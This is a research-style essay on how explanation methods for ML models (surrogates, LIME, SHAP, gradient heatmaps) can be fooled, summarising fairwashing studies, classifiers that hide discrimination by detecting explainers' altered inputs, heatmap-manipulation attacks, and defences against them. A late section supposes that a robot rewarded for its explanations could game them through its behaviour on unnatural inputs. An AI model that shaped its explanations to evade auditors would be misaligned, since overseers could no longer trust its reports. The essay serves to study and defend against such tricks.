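VIPER assumes that the network and its Q-values do not change over time, which Bastani and colleagues say is typically true in practice. The assumption holds for a finished network, but a robot that keeps learning can violate it by changing its action in a state the tree already covers. The robot can also move into states that were rare in the tree's training data.

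Suppose that, after the change in visiting hours, the network also learns to take the ramp in 50 of the 700 states where it used to stay in the corridor. The tree still predicts the corridor in those 50 states.

| | Corridor states matched | Ramp states matched | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 980 of 980 | 6 of 20 | 98.6% |
| Longer visiting hours | 700 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 79.0% |
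| Longer hours and new learning | 650 of 650 | 90 of 350 | 74.0% |

An engineer who sees only the last figure can't tell that most of the loss came from the visitors. The engineer can separate the causes by keeping the original log, running the updated network on the logged states, and counting the actions that have changed. The count is zero after the change in visiting hours alone, and would be about 70 of the 980 old corridor states after the new learning, if actions in those states changed at the same rate.

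Refitting the tree to a new log can repair both losses for the states in that log. It can't help the nurses who already planned their rounds around the old tree, and it provides little information about situations missing from the new log, such as a fire drill. If training continues, the new tree immediately starts to become outdated, as can happen to probes, small models that read information from a language model's internal states, while the language model trains. More frequent refitting shortens the time the tree is out of date but can give staff a different-looking tree every week, since a small change in the data can alter a tree's first split and everything below it.

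Even a perfectly fresh tree has another limitation, because the same actions can come from different computations.

### Policies that act alike and differ inside

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for such policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They computed an optimal policy for a task and trained several neural networks to copy it, changing only the random seed. For each network, they built the complete chain of states it could reach, with the probability of every transition. Two networks with identical chains behave identically in that environment. Comparing logs of trips can't establish this when chance affects the outcomes, because the same policy can succeed on one trip and fail on the next.

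Gross and colleagues ranked the input features of the networks with identical chains by averaging gradients over all states, and found that networks could behave identically but have different rankings. The difference also mattered in practice when they changed the environment, because groups of these networks that chose actions jointly could then be more robust than individual members.

A surrogate built from the behaviour of these networks cannot distinguish them, because their logs have the same distribution and the fitting procedure returns the same tree for each, apart from sampling noise. In the paper's illustration, one network relies mostly on the fuel level and another on its coordinates. A tree that splits on fuel first has perfect fidelity to both but misdescribes at least one.

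However, the gradients measure this difference imperfectly. States in these tasks are lists of whole numbers, and a gradient measures the response to changes too small to occur between real states. Different rankings therefore prove that the networks differ as mathematical functions, but not that they use different features to choose between states that occur in the tasks.

Suppose two delivery robots run different networks. One detects people in the camera image, and the other detects an illuminated "visiting hours" sign on the wall. The sign is lit exactly when the corridor is crowded, so both robots choose the same routes, and the tree "light parcel and crowd, take the ramp" matches the behaviour of both perfectly. If the sign is removed, the second robot will drive into the visitors because its network doesn't detect people.

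Among classifiers, one surrogate can fit models that differ even more. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted a logistic regression to a deep neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The regression agreed with the network on 95% of people. It also agreed on 94%, 95% and 93% of people with three models of other kinds, which stood in for later updates of the network. One of the three was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and the same regression can hardly describe faithfully how both a neural network and a forest reach their answers. An auditor who relied on a drop in fidelity to detect a change of model would have missed the network being replaced by a different kind of model.

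The researchers had also required the regression to look fairer than the network, which was the real subject of their experiment.

### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) described how a company could defend an unfair model by publishing a fairer surrogate of it. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often two groups received favourable predictions.

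A simple example shows why this works. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 30% of women. A surrogate closes the gap if it approves another 20% of all the women and matches the model on everyone else. If half the applicants are women, fidelity falls by 10 points. If only a tenth are women, it falls by 2 points, so a surrogate could have 98% fidelity and show no discrimination. Like the robot's ramp states, the women are then too few to affect the overall score much.

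To find such surrogates automatically, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, that searches for rule lists (chains of if-then statements) that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK.

Error is the share of people on whom the rule list and the model disagree, and K is the number of rules. A larger β makes the search favour lists that look fair over lists that match the model. For each dataset, the researchers tried 12 combinations of β and λ and generated 50 rule lists with each. They kept the lists with at most half the model's unfairness and picked the one with the highest fidelity. The models were random forests. The people were a "suing group" that had demanded an explanation.

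On census data, the winning list matched the model's predictions for 90.8% of people and cut the apparent gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. On Florida re-arrest data, it cut the apparent gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but matched the model's predictions for only 74.8% of people, which a careful auditor might reject. An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the census model and last for its surrogate.

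Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had classed as low earners and around whom its predictions were noticeably unfair. With β at 0.9, they found for each woman a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

In later experiments, reported in 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues tested four datasets, four kinds of model and four definitions of fairness. They found logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the model, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the four datasets. Fidelity was only slightly lower than for surrogates without a fairness requirement. The results were similar for people whose data the provider did not have when fitting the surrogate, so an auditor can't reliably expose the trick by testing the surrogate on a second group of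 complainants.

In all these experiments, the researchers played the dishonest provider and selected the surrogates through their own search. The model never changed. Fairwashing is therefore closely related to manipulation, in which a person alters the model, and is not evidence that a learner shapes its own explanations. It does show how much freedom a fidelity score leaves any process to select surrogates for something other than faithfulness.

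#### Checking fidelity group by group

The 2021 paper suggested that low fidelity on particular subgroups might reveal that a surrogate is fairwashed. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test in *Washing The Unwashable*.

They first showed that a surrogate can understate unfairness without anyone intending it. Take the lender again, and suppose an honest surrogate reproduces 95% of the model's approvals and wrongly approves 5% of its rejections, in both groups alike. It approves 50% of men and 32% of women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. In general, if the model's gap is δ and the surrogate's true-positive and false-positive rates are T and F in both groups, the gap shrinks by

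δ · (1 + F − T).

This is zero only if the model is fair or the surrogate reproduces it perfectly. An auditor therefore can't treat a smaller gap as proof of fraud.

The test, called FRAUD-Detect, compares a surrogate's errors across groups. To equalise approval rates, a fairwashed surrogate has to approve too many women, reject too many men, or both, so its error rates for the two groups move apart. FRAUD-Detect measures this difference with a standard statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold. The test needs both models' predictions and each person's group, but no access to the model's internals. In one experiment on the re-arrest data, halving the gap that a decision tree displayed made the divergence about four times as large.

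A provider who knows about the test can search for a surrogate that passes it. For one re-arrest model with a gap of 0.214, a surrogate with no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107. The provider can therefore still hide half the gap, though Shamsabadi and colleagues count this as a success because the provider can't make it disappear. The threshold can't be set arbitrarily low, because honest surrogates also make somewhat different errors in different groups.

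*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no method eliminates fairwashing in general. It also describes a different check, in which an auditor computes how much unfairness varies among all surrogates of similar fidelity. This shows how much room a provider had to cheat, but it can't show that the provider did. Aïvodji and colleagues found that unfairness varied more on the census data than on the re-arrest data, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

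All these tests depend on who is in the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) discusses providers who choose the audited records so that a biased system looks fair while the sample still resembles the real population. A group of complainants is harder to rig this way because the provider didn't select it. For the robot, the equivalent safeguard is to have someone other than the vendor choose the trips used to test the tree, and to report results for the corridor and the ramp separately.

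### Whether to use surrogates at all

Rudin would avoid these problems by training a model that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is its own explanation, so a provider has no separate surrogate to choose. If the model keeps learning, anyone who reads the current version still reads the rule that makes the decisions.

For data with meaningful features, Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that requires more than 130 pieces of information, to predict re-arrest. Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset,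 but that interpreting the models led to corrections in the data that improved performance significantly.

A surrogate can also mislead in the opposite direction from fairwashing, by using race when the model it imitates does not. Rudin argues that this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin proposes that people who continue to use surrogates call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations".

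Some of the game results support Rudin's case for policies too. On Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues' trees earned almost exactly the same return as the DQN and PPO networks, and on RoadRunner they earned 98.9% and 102.7% as much. If a tree performs as well as the network, people could use the tree instead, and its fidelity to the network would no longer matter. However, these trees receive their inputs from an image network, so part of the computation remains opaque. On LunarLander, where the inputs are readable quantities such as speed and angle, the trees earned 18% to 54% less than the networks.

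Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects instead to the step from "surrogates contain falsehoods" to "surrogates are bad explanations". Scientists often use false descriptions. The ideal gas law assumes that particles don't interact, and the map of the London Underground straightens tunnels that bend. Both are successful idealisations because they distort only what makes no difference to their purpose. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed in 2021 that emissions from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time but shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

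On this view a surrogate needs a stated use, and its errors count against it only if they affect that use. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly calls the idea of an explanation without a purpose the most important misconception in the field. The robot's 98.6% fidelity tree is good enough for a porter who wants to know how busy the corridor will be on a quiet day. A safety officer who wants to know when the robot will climb the ramp should not rely on it, because it misses 14 of 20 cases.

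Sullivan applied this standard to leading attribution methods, and to methods that look for the smallest change in an input that would reverse a decision, and found that they often fail it. The reply therefore doesn't justify current practice, and Sullivan doesn't claim that it does. Rudin and Sullivan also disagree less than they first appear to, because a "summary of predictions" for a stated set of cases is a partial description with a stated use.

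Physicists can tell which distortions in their gas equations are harmless, because they can put the particle interactions back in, term by term, and see that the corrections become negligible at low pressure. People can't check a neural network's surrogate this way, since they turn to a surrogate precisely because they don't know what makes a difference inside the network. As a cruder test, the engineers can take the situations that a stated use covers, vary the crowd, the parcel and the sign on the wall one at a time, and check that the network and the tree respond alike. If they can't run such tests, Rudin's objection stands, because the tree may have left out what the robot was looking at.

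## Models that behave differently on the inputs LIME and SHAP use

Changing one thing at a time is a sensible way to find out what a network responds to, and LIME and SHAP both automate a version of it. But it produces situations that never occur. If the visiting-hours sign is lit exactly when the corridor is crowded, a lit sign above an empty corridor appears in neither the trip logs nor the network's training data.

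The same thing happens with records in a table. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, and SHAP replaces the features it hides with values from elsewhere in the data. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. If SHAP keeps the size of a large house and hides its price, many of the altered records will combine that size with the price of a small house.

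Training barely constrains what a model does with such inputs. Suppose the parcel is light, write 1 for a crowd or a lit sign and 0 for an empty corridor or a dark sign, and let the network's score for the ramp be

score = sign + c · (crowd − sign).

On every real trip the two features are equal and the bracket is zero, so every value of c gives the same score, and training on real trips does not favor any of them. The network uses only the sign when c = 0 and only the crowd when c = 1. When c = 3, it gives a lit sign above an empty corridor a score of −2, which is nonsense but does no harm as long as the robot never meets such a corridor. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that whenever features obey constraints like this one, any model belongs to a large family of models that agree on all the data but have different ordinary SHAP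 scores.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how much the scores can change. In their test, the outcome equalled the first of two strongly correlated features. They took a perfect model and added five times the second feature to its output, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. The test error stayed at zero, but ordinary Shapley values ranked the second feature above the first for more than half of 500 data points.

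### A classifier with two rules

In 2020, Slack and colleagues used this freedom to disguise a discriminatory classifier. They worked with the Florida re-arrest data (6,172 defendants), a dataset on crime in 1,994 American communities, and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For each one they wrote a classifier that used a single sensitive feature and nothing else. It was race for the defendants, the white share of the population for the communities, and gender for the loan applicants. They then combined it with a harmless rule:

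e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the discriminatory classifier and ψ is the harmless rule, which relies on a decoy feature unconnected to race or gender. A separate detector checks whether x looks real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare the trick to "dieselgate", in which car makers installed software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

The researchers built one version against LIME and another against SHAP, and tested them on records they had held back.

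| | LIME ranks the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | The same, with two decoys | SHAP version agrees with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The versions built against LIME made the same predictions as f on every held-out record. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and the decoy feature's went from 0.0 to 0.42. Changing LIME's distance measure or the width of its neighbourhood made no difference.

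SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the requirement that its scores add up to the whole gap between the model's output for a defendant and its average output. The defendant's own record is real, so that output comes from the race rule. If no single feature explains the gap, SHAP tends to spread it over several. With two decoys, the harmless rule depended on both in combination, so neither could receive the full score, and race remained the top-ranked feature more often.

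SHAP's altered records are also harder to tell from real ones, because they combine values that each occur in the data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the experiment in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and found that the detector's accuracy, averaged over real and altered records, was 99% for LIME and between 71% and 85% for SHAP.

A detector can mistake altered records for real ones, which exposes the race rule, or real records for altered ones, which applies the harmless rule to real people. The SHAP version for the communities disagreed with f on a quarter of real cases. If the decoy matched f half the time by chance, the harmless rule must have decided about half of all real cases, so hiding the discrimination from SHAP also reduced it considerably.

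### Whether LIME's explanation is false

In one sense LIME's explanation was correct, because its linear model describes how the output varies across the altered copies, and on those copies the decoy determined the output. Running LIME with ten times as many copies would give the same result.

It is still an unfaithful explanation of the decision about the defendant, because the race rule produced that decision. The model uses race for records that look real and the decoy for all others, and a list with one coefficient per feature can't express that. The harm comes from applying a description of how the model treats altered records to a real person, and LIME's output includes no warning against doing so.

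If engineers ignored behaviour on unnatural inputs, they could not tell from the outside which robot in the surrogate example detects people and which detects the sign. To tell them apart, they need an input that shows the crowd without the sign or the sign without the crowd.

An explanation should cover the unnatural inputs that could plausibly arise in the use it is meant for. For example, a hospital may well take the sign down one day, but its corridors will never contain LIME's grey patches. LIME and SHAP produce a single set of scores from both kinds of input.

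### Making the altered inputs more realistic

If a model hides its use of a sensitive feature by telling altered records from real ones, more realistic records should prevent this. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, trained a generative network to produce realistic records similar to the one being explained, and fitted LIME's linear model to those. They then counted how often LIME ranked the sensitive feature first.

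| | Ordinary LIME | LIME with generated records | The same, against an attacker who has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 0% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
| German credit | 0% | 61.2% | 16.8% |
| Communities | 0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

The method stopped the original disguise on the re-arrest data but had little effect on it in the communities data. Discarding the least realistic records there raised the figure only from 2.2% to 7.0%, although it brought the sensitive feature into the top ten of 100 features in 84% of cases. The last column is the fairer test, because a company that knows an auditor's method can train its detector on the same generator.

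Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also gave the attacker the improved generators. The best of their three, built from random forests, made both LIME and SHAP harder to deceive, but LIME again failed on the communities dataset. They suspect that its features depend on each other too strictly. For example, the population shares of different groups have to add up to one, so records from a generator that gets this slightly wrong can be told apart from real ones. A related method called IME, which estimates Shapley values by swapping in existing feature values, was fairly robust without any changes.

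Better sampling also changed LIME's explanations of ordinary models with no disguise. These differed considerably from the original LIME's, while the modified SHAP's explanations were almost the same as the original's. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists another defence for SHAP, which is to fill in hidden features with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the correlations in the data.

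### Shapley values that use only realistic inputs

A more thorough approach changes the definition of the score. In Lundberg and Lee's theory, the expected output given some known features is an average over cases that match those features, so if the corridor is known to be crowded, the sign is lit in the cases being averaged. Scores defined this way are called *conditional* Shapley values, and they never need an unrealistic input. Calculating them takes a lot of computation, so Lundberg and Lee's software approximates the average by drawing the hidden features as if they were independent of the known ones, which gives the ordinary SHAP scores.

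The robot's formula shows what each version does. Suppose the corridor is crowded half the time. The score on a crowded trip is 1, and the average score is ½.

| | Ordinary: sign | Ordinary: crowd | Conditional: sign | Conditional: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| c = 1 | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| c = 3 | −1 | 1½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Conditional Shapley values depend only on a model's behaviour on real data, so a second rule for unnatural inputs doesn't affect them if they are estimated accurately. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of people, but its ordinary Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

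The table also shows a drawback of the conditional version, which gives the crowd half the credit at c = 0 even though the network ignores the crowd there. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with the same structure to argue that the conditional version is wrong in principle. They write that to learn what an input does, one has to set it and leave the others as they usually are, because merely observing it also changes what one should expect of the others. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's software computes the right quantity, even though the theory behind it specifies the conditional version.

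Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between ordinary and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In one test, they predicted loan defaults, then changed each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by ordinary Shapley values. This had to happen, because in a linear model a feature's ordinary Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. In the other test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they found more of the 40 using conditional values. The fitted model had picked only a few genes from each correlated group, but a biologist wants to know about the whole group.

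An audit for discrimination could call for either version. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, but conditional values still gave that feature credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. Crediting an unused feature is an error when a bank customer asks what to change, but it may be what a regulator wants when they suspect that a lender has removed gender from its model and kept close substitutes. Frye and colleagues' penalised network could be such a case, where the model doesn't use sex but still treats the sexes differently.

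Taufiq and colleagues rebuilt the disguise on the re-arrest and communities data with decoys that correlated with race. Conditional values then ranked a decoy first more often than race, although the model used only race on realistic inputs. Their own method, ManifoldShap, sets features independently, as ordinary SHAP does, but leaves out any altered input that falls outside a chosen region of realistic data. It ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first. This test was close to a best case for ManifoldShap, because the experiment used the same region to decide where the harmless rule applied. A larger region lets in more unnatural inputs, while a smaller one gives more credit to features the model ignores.

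Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, use no altered inputs, so the harmless rule never runs. They fit an additive model to outputs that the system has already produced, and score each feature by how much knowing its value should change a guess about the output. But like conditional values, these scores measure what predicts the output, which can include features the model never receives. In one patient's case, an age of 30 lowered a diabetes model's predicted risk according to this method and raised it according to SHAP. Both can be right, because learning that a patient is 30 may lower the output we expect even if changing the age to 30 would raise the output.

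Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, matched or nearly matched the best existing estimates in a fraction of the time, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions controversial. Realistic inputs also may not help the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in a test with human analysts that conditional values made them significantly more confident but no more accurate.

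### Detecting the second rule

An auditor can also test whether a model treats altered records differently from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer's test compares the model's answer for each record with its answers for the nearest real records. It flags the model if this match is much worse for altered records than for real ones. The auditor needs only the model's final decisions and an independent sample of real records.

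With the right threshold, the test caught every disguised model and flagged no honest one. Against SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. Against LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because an honest re-arrest model scored 0.11 and a disguised communities model scored 0.12. An auditor with a new dataset could not know where such a narrow gap lies.

Carmichael and Scheirer also used their method to repair explanations, by discarding altered records with abnormal answers and generating replacements. On the re-arrest data with two decoys, this raised the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model used from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for the undisguised model.

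In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined the two explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. A disguise fails against LIME until its detector is quite accurate and then works almost completely, whereas against SHAP it starts working with a poor detector and improves gradually. They hoped the product would resist disguises with poor detectors, as LIME does, and lose that resistance only gradually, as SHAP does. On the re-arrest data, the product ranked race first in more than 80% of cases until the detector's accuracy reached about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, after which the share declined slowly. But they tested it only against disguises built for LIME or for SHAP. They acknowledge that nobody has built one against the product, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHLIME would resist an attack designed for it.

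### What this shows about learners

In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people manipulated the explanations by writing both of the model's rules and deciding when each would apply. The experiment shows that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME reports a harmless decoy, but not that training would ever produce such a model.

Ordinary training leaves a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs largely to chance, which doesn't bias explanations towards looking harmless but can still make them wrong. Frye and colleagues trained a standard outlier detector on artificial data in which an outlier was a record whose first five features broke the usual correlations. The detector was 100% accurate, but ordinary Shapley values failed to give those five features the highest scores in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two thirds when it had the most. Nobody had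 tampered with the model. Its answers on the altered records were reasonable, because the explainer had created outliers by mixing features from different records.

The census network comes closer to a learner that changes its own explanation, because nobody wrote a second rule for it. The researchers added a penalty to the loss, and gradient descent found a network that behaved almost the same but had a Shapley value of zero for sex. They chose the penalty to get this result, so this is also manipulation, carried out through training. But the search would have run the same way if they had added the penalty for some other reason.

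Suppose the robot's engineers reward it for explanations in which LIME gives the crowd a high score. Its answers to images with grey patches now affect the reward but never affect a delivery. Changing only those answers could raise the reward without slowing the robot down, whereas changing how it chooses its route might slow it. SHAP's altered inputs are closer to real ones, so changing the robot's answers to them would probably also affect some deliveries, as it affected a quarter of the decisions about communities. If training does raise the reward by changing answers to altered inputs, the effect should therefore appear in LIME's explanations first.

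Carmichael and Scheirer's test could be used to look for the effect, since it measures how differently a model behaves on altered inputs, whatever the cause. But the honest models in their experiments were simple hand-written rules. Researchers would need to know how high ordinary trained networks score when explanations played no part in their training before they could treat a high score as a sign of gaming.

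## Changing gradient explanations without changing predictions

LIME and SHAP can mislead because they run a model on altered inputs. A gradient map takes the derivative at the real input and needs no altered ones, but it has a related weakness. Take the robot's two-feature score for the ramp again, with x₁ for the sign, x₂ for the crowd and λ in place of c:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁).

The two features are equal on every real trip, so changing λ doesn't change the score on those trips. It does change the gradient, which is (1 − λ, λ). In the gradient map, all the credit goes to x₁ when λ = 0 and to x₂ when λ = 1. When λ = 3, the map is (−2, 3).

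The derivative with respect to x₁ measures how the output changes when x₁ moves slightly and x₂ stays fixed, which never happens in the data. A gradient map therefore also depends on inputs that never occur, although they are extremely close to real ones. Better sampling can't fix this, because the method doesn't use sampling.

### Thin data in a large space

A colour photograph 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers. Almost every choice of those numbers looks like static, so photographs occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. A few directions from any photograph lead to other plausible photographs, such as the same scene with the light a little lower, and the rest lead off the surface. Training determines a network's outputs on the surface, and therefore their slopes along it, but not their slopes in the directions that lead off it.

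Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned this into a theorem. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface S with d dimensions, inside an input space with a much larger number of dimensions D, and that the classifier g has bounded derivatives. Then for any target map h there is another classifier g̃ that gives exactly the same output as g everywhere on S, and whose gradient at every point of S satisfies

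(1/D) · Σᵢ (∂g̃/∂xᵢ − hᵢ)² ≤ d/D.

The proof scales all derivatives and target values to lie between −½ and ½, and uses coordinates that follow the surface. In the D − d directions that leave the surface, it sets the slopes of g̃ equal to the target. In the d directions along the surface, the slopes cannot change, and each adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, so the average squared error is at most d/D. If photographs with 3,072 numbers varied in only 30 directions, this bound would be about 0.01. In the two-feature example the bound is ½, which is weak, and the fixed slope along the surface means that the two entries of the gradient always add up to 1.

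The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training will find it. Real photographs also lie only approximately on the thin surface the theorem assumes. Anders and colleagues therefore also trained networks on three image datasets to match an ordinary network's outputs while producing a map in the shape of the number 42 for every image. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored about 0.8 against the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single network could produce the false map under three gradient-based methods.

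Their other example is a bank whose classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000). A bar chart of the new gradient shows large bars for income and taxes and no visible bar for gender.

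Gender's entry is still 0.9 because no other input duplicates gender. The bank has made that entry look small beside the two larger financial entries, but an auditor who noticed that their contributions almost cancel for every applicant would find it again.

### Fine-tuning a network for its heatmap

The year before, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had changed the heatmaps of much larger networks. They took three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained them further on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the heatmap. Other researchers use objectives of the same form to improve a model through its explanations, but here bad explanations lowered the penalty.

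They attacked two methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM weights each activation map of a late layer by its gradient and combines the maps into a coarse heatmap. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. One penalty pushed the heatmap towards the border of the image, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and a third moved the heatmap's centre away from its old position. They then counted how many of 10,000 new images had a heatmap that met a preset threshold for success.

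| Penalty | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Lower the top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Move the centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

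Heo and colleagues report that changing the explanations lowered top-1 accuracy (how often the network's first guess is right) by around 2% and top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) by around 1%. In the worst case, ResNet50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.0%.

A harder test was to swap the explanations for the elephant and the fire engine in pictures that contained both. With LRP on VGG19, this worked for about 95% of the pictures. On DenseNet121, the swap almost never met the threshold, though some heatmaps visibly changed.

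Using a different explanation method from the one the developer attacked protects an auditor only sometimes. When the penalty moved the centre of LRP's heatmap, Grad-CAM's heatmap also met the threshold for 50% to 67% of images, depending on the network. Attacks on Grad-CAM usually affected LRP less, and the frame penalty on Grad-CAM changed LRP's maps in fewer than 6% of cases. Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to both methods' use of gradients, but do not explain the asymmetry.

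A heatmap that always highlights the image's border would make most auditors suspicious. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks to produce a false map that also highlights the border but is about as spread out as the maps of some normally trained networks, so a check on how concentrated the map is would miss it. It proposes, as a remedy, a map computed from the model's whole decision rather than one class's score.

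People chose the false maps, so all of this is human manipulation through training, like Frye and colleagues' penalty on the census network. The effect held on images not used in training.

### Altering the image and leaving the network alone

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the pictures instead. Given an image x and a target map, they searched by gradient descent for a nearby image x′ that minimises

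‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two. With a few thousand steps per image, they made a picture of a dog produce the heatmap of a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and people could hardly see the difference between the two pictures. In one case the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it.

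They attribute this to geometry. The images to which the network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point on it is perpendicular to the surface. A small step along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but it can turn the gradient a long way if the surface bends sharply, and barely turns it if the surface is nearly flat.

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Their output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps from one piece to the next, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes.

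Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for networks that replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. Write n for the gradient scaled to length one. Then for two nearby points p and q with the same score,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ · dist(p, q) ≤ βC · dist(p, q).

Here κ is the sharpest curvature in the area, C depends on the network's weights, and the distance is measured along the surface. The theorem requires that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby. A smaller β gives a tighter limit on how far anyone can turn the map. For ReLU itself, β is infinite, so the bound sets no limit.

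Later attacks need less access to the model and work on other kinds of data. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed image explanations in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, distorted the heatmaps of fake-speech detectors by adding inaudible sounds. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steers the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, towards chosen targets.

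These attacks change the image but not the learner, and the new map is the correct gradient, or the correct output of whatever method produced it, at the new image. They show that a map made for one image may not describe how the model treats similar images. A robot chooses some of its own inputs by where it stops and which way it points its camera, so in principle it could come to favour views with agreeable maps. But the attackers adjusted individual pixels, and a robot has far less control over what it sees.

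### Keeping only the direction of the data

In the two-feature example, all the freedom lies across the data and none lies along it. Anders and colleagues therefore project the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. Here the only such direction is (1, 1), and the projection is

[(1 − λ) · 1 + λ · 1] / 2 · (1, 1) = (½, ½).

λ has dropped out, so a developer can no longer choose the map. The remedy also works on the bank. Projected, both the original classifier and the disguised one give about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), with gender far ahead.

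But the projection has the same drawback as conditional Shapley values: it hides which feature the model uses. The robot that detects people and the robot that detects the sign would have identical maps. Similarly, the projected map does not show the extra term in the bank's score, which would no longer be zero if the tax rate rose to 50% and would then outweigh everything else in the score.

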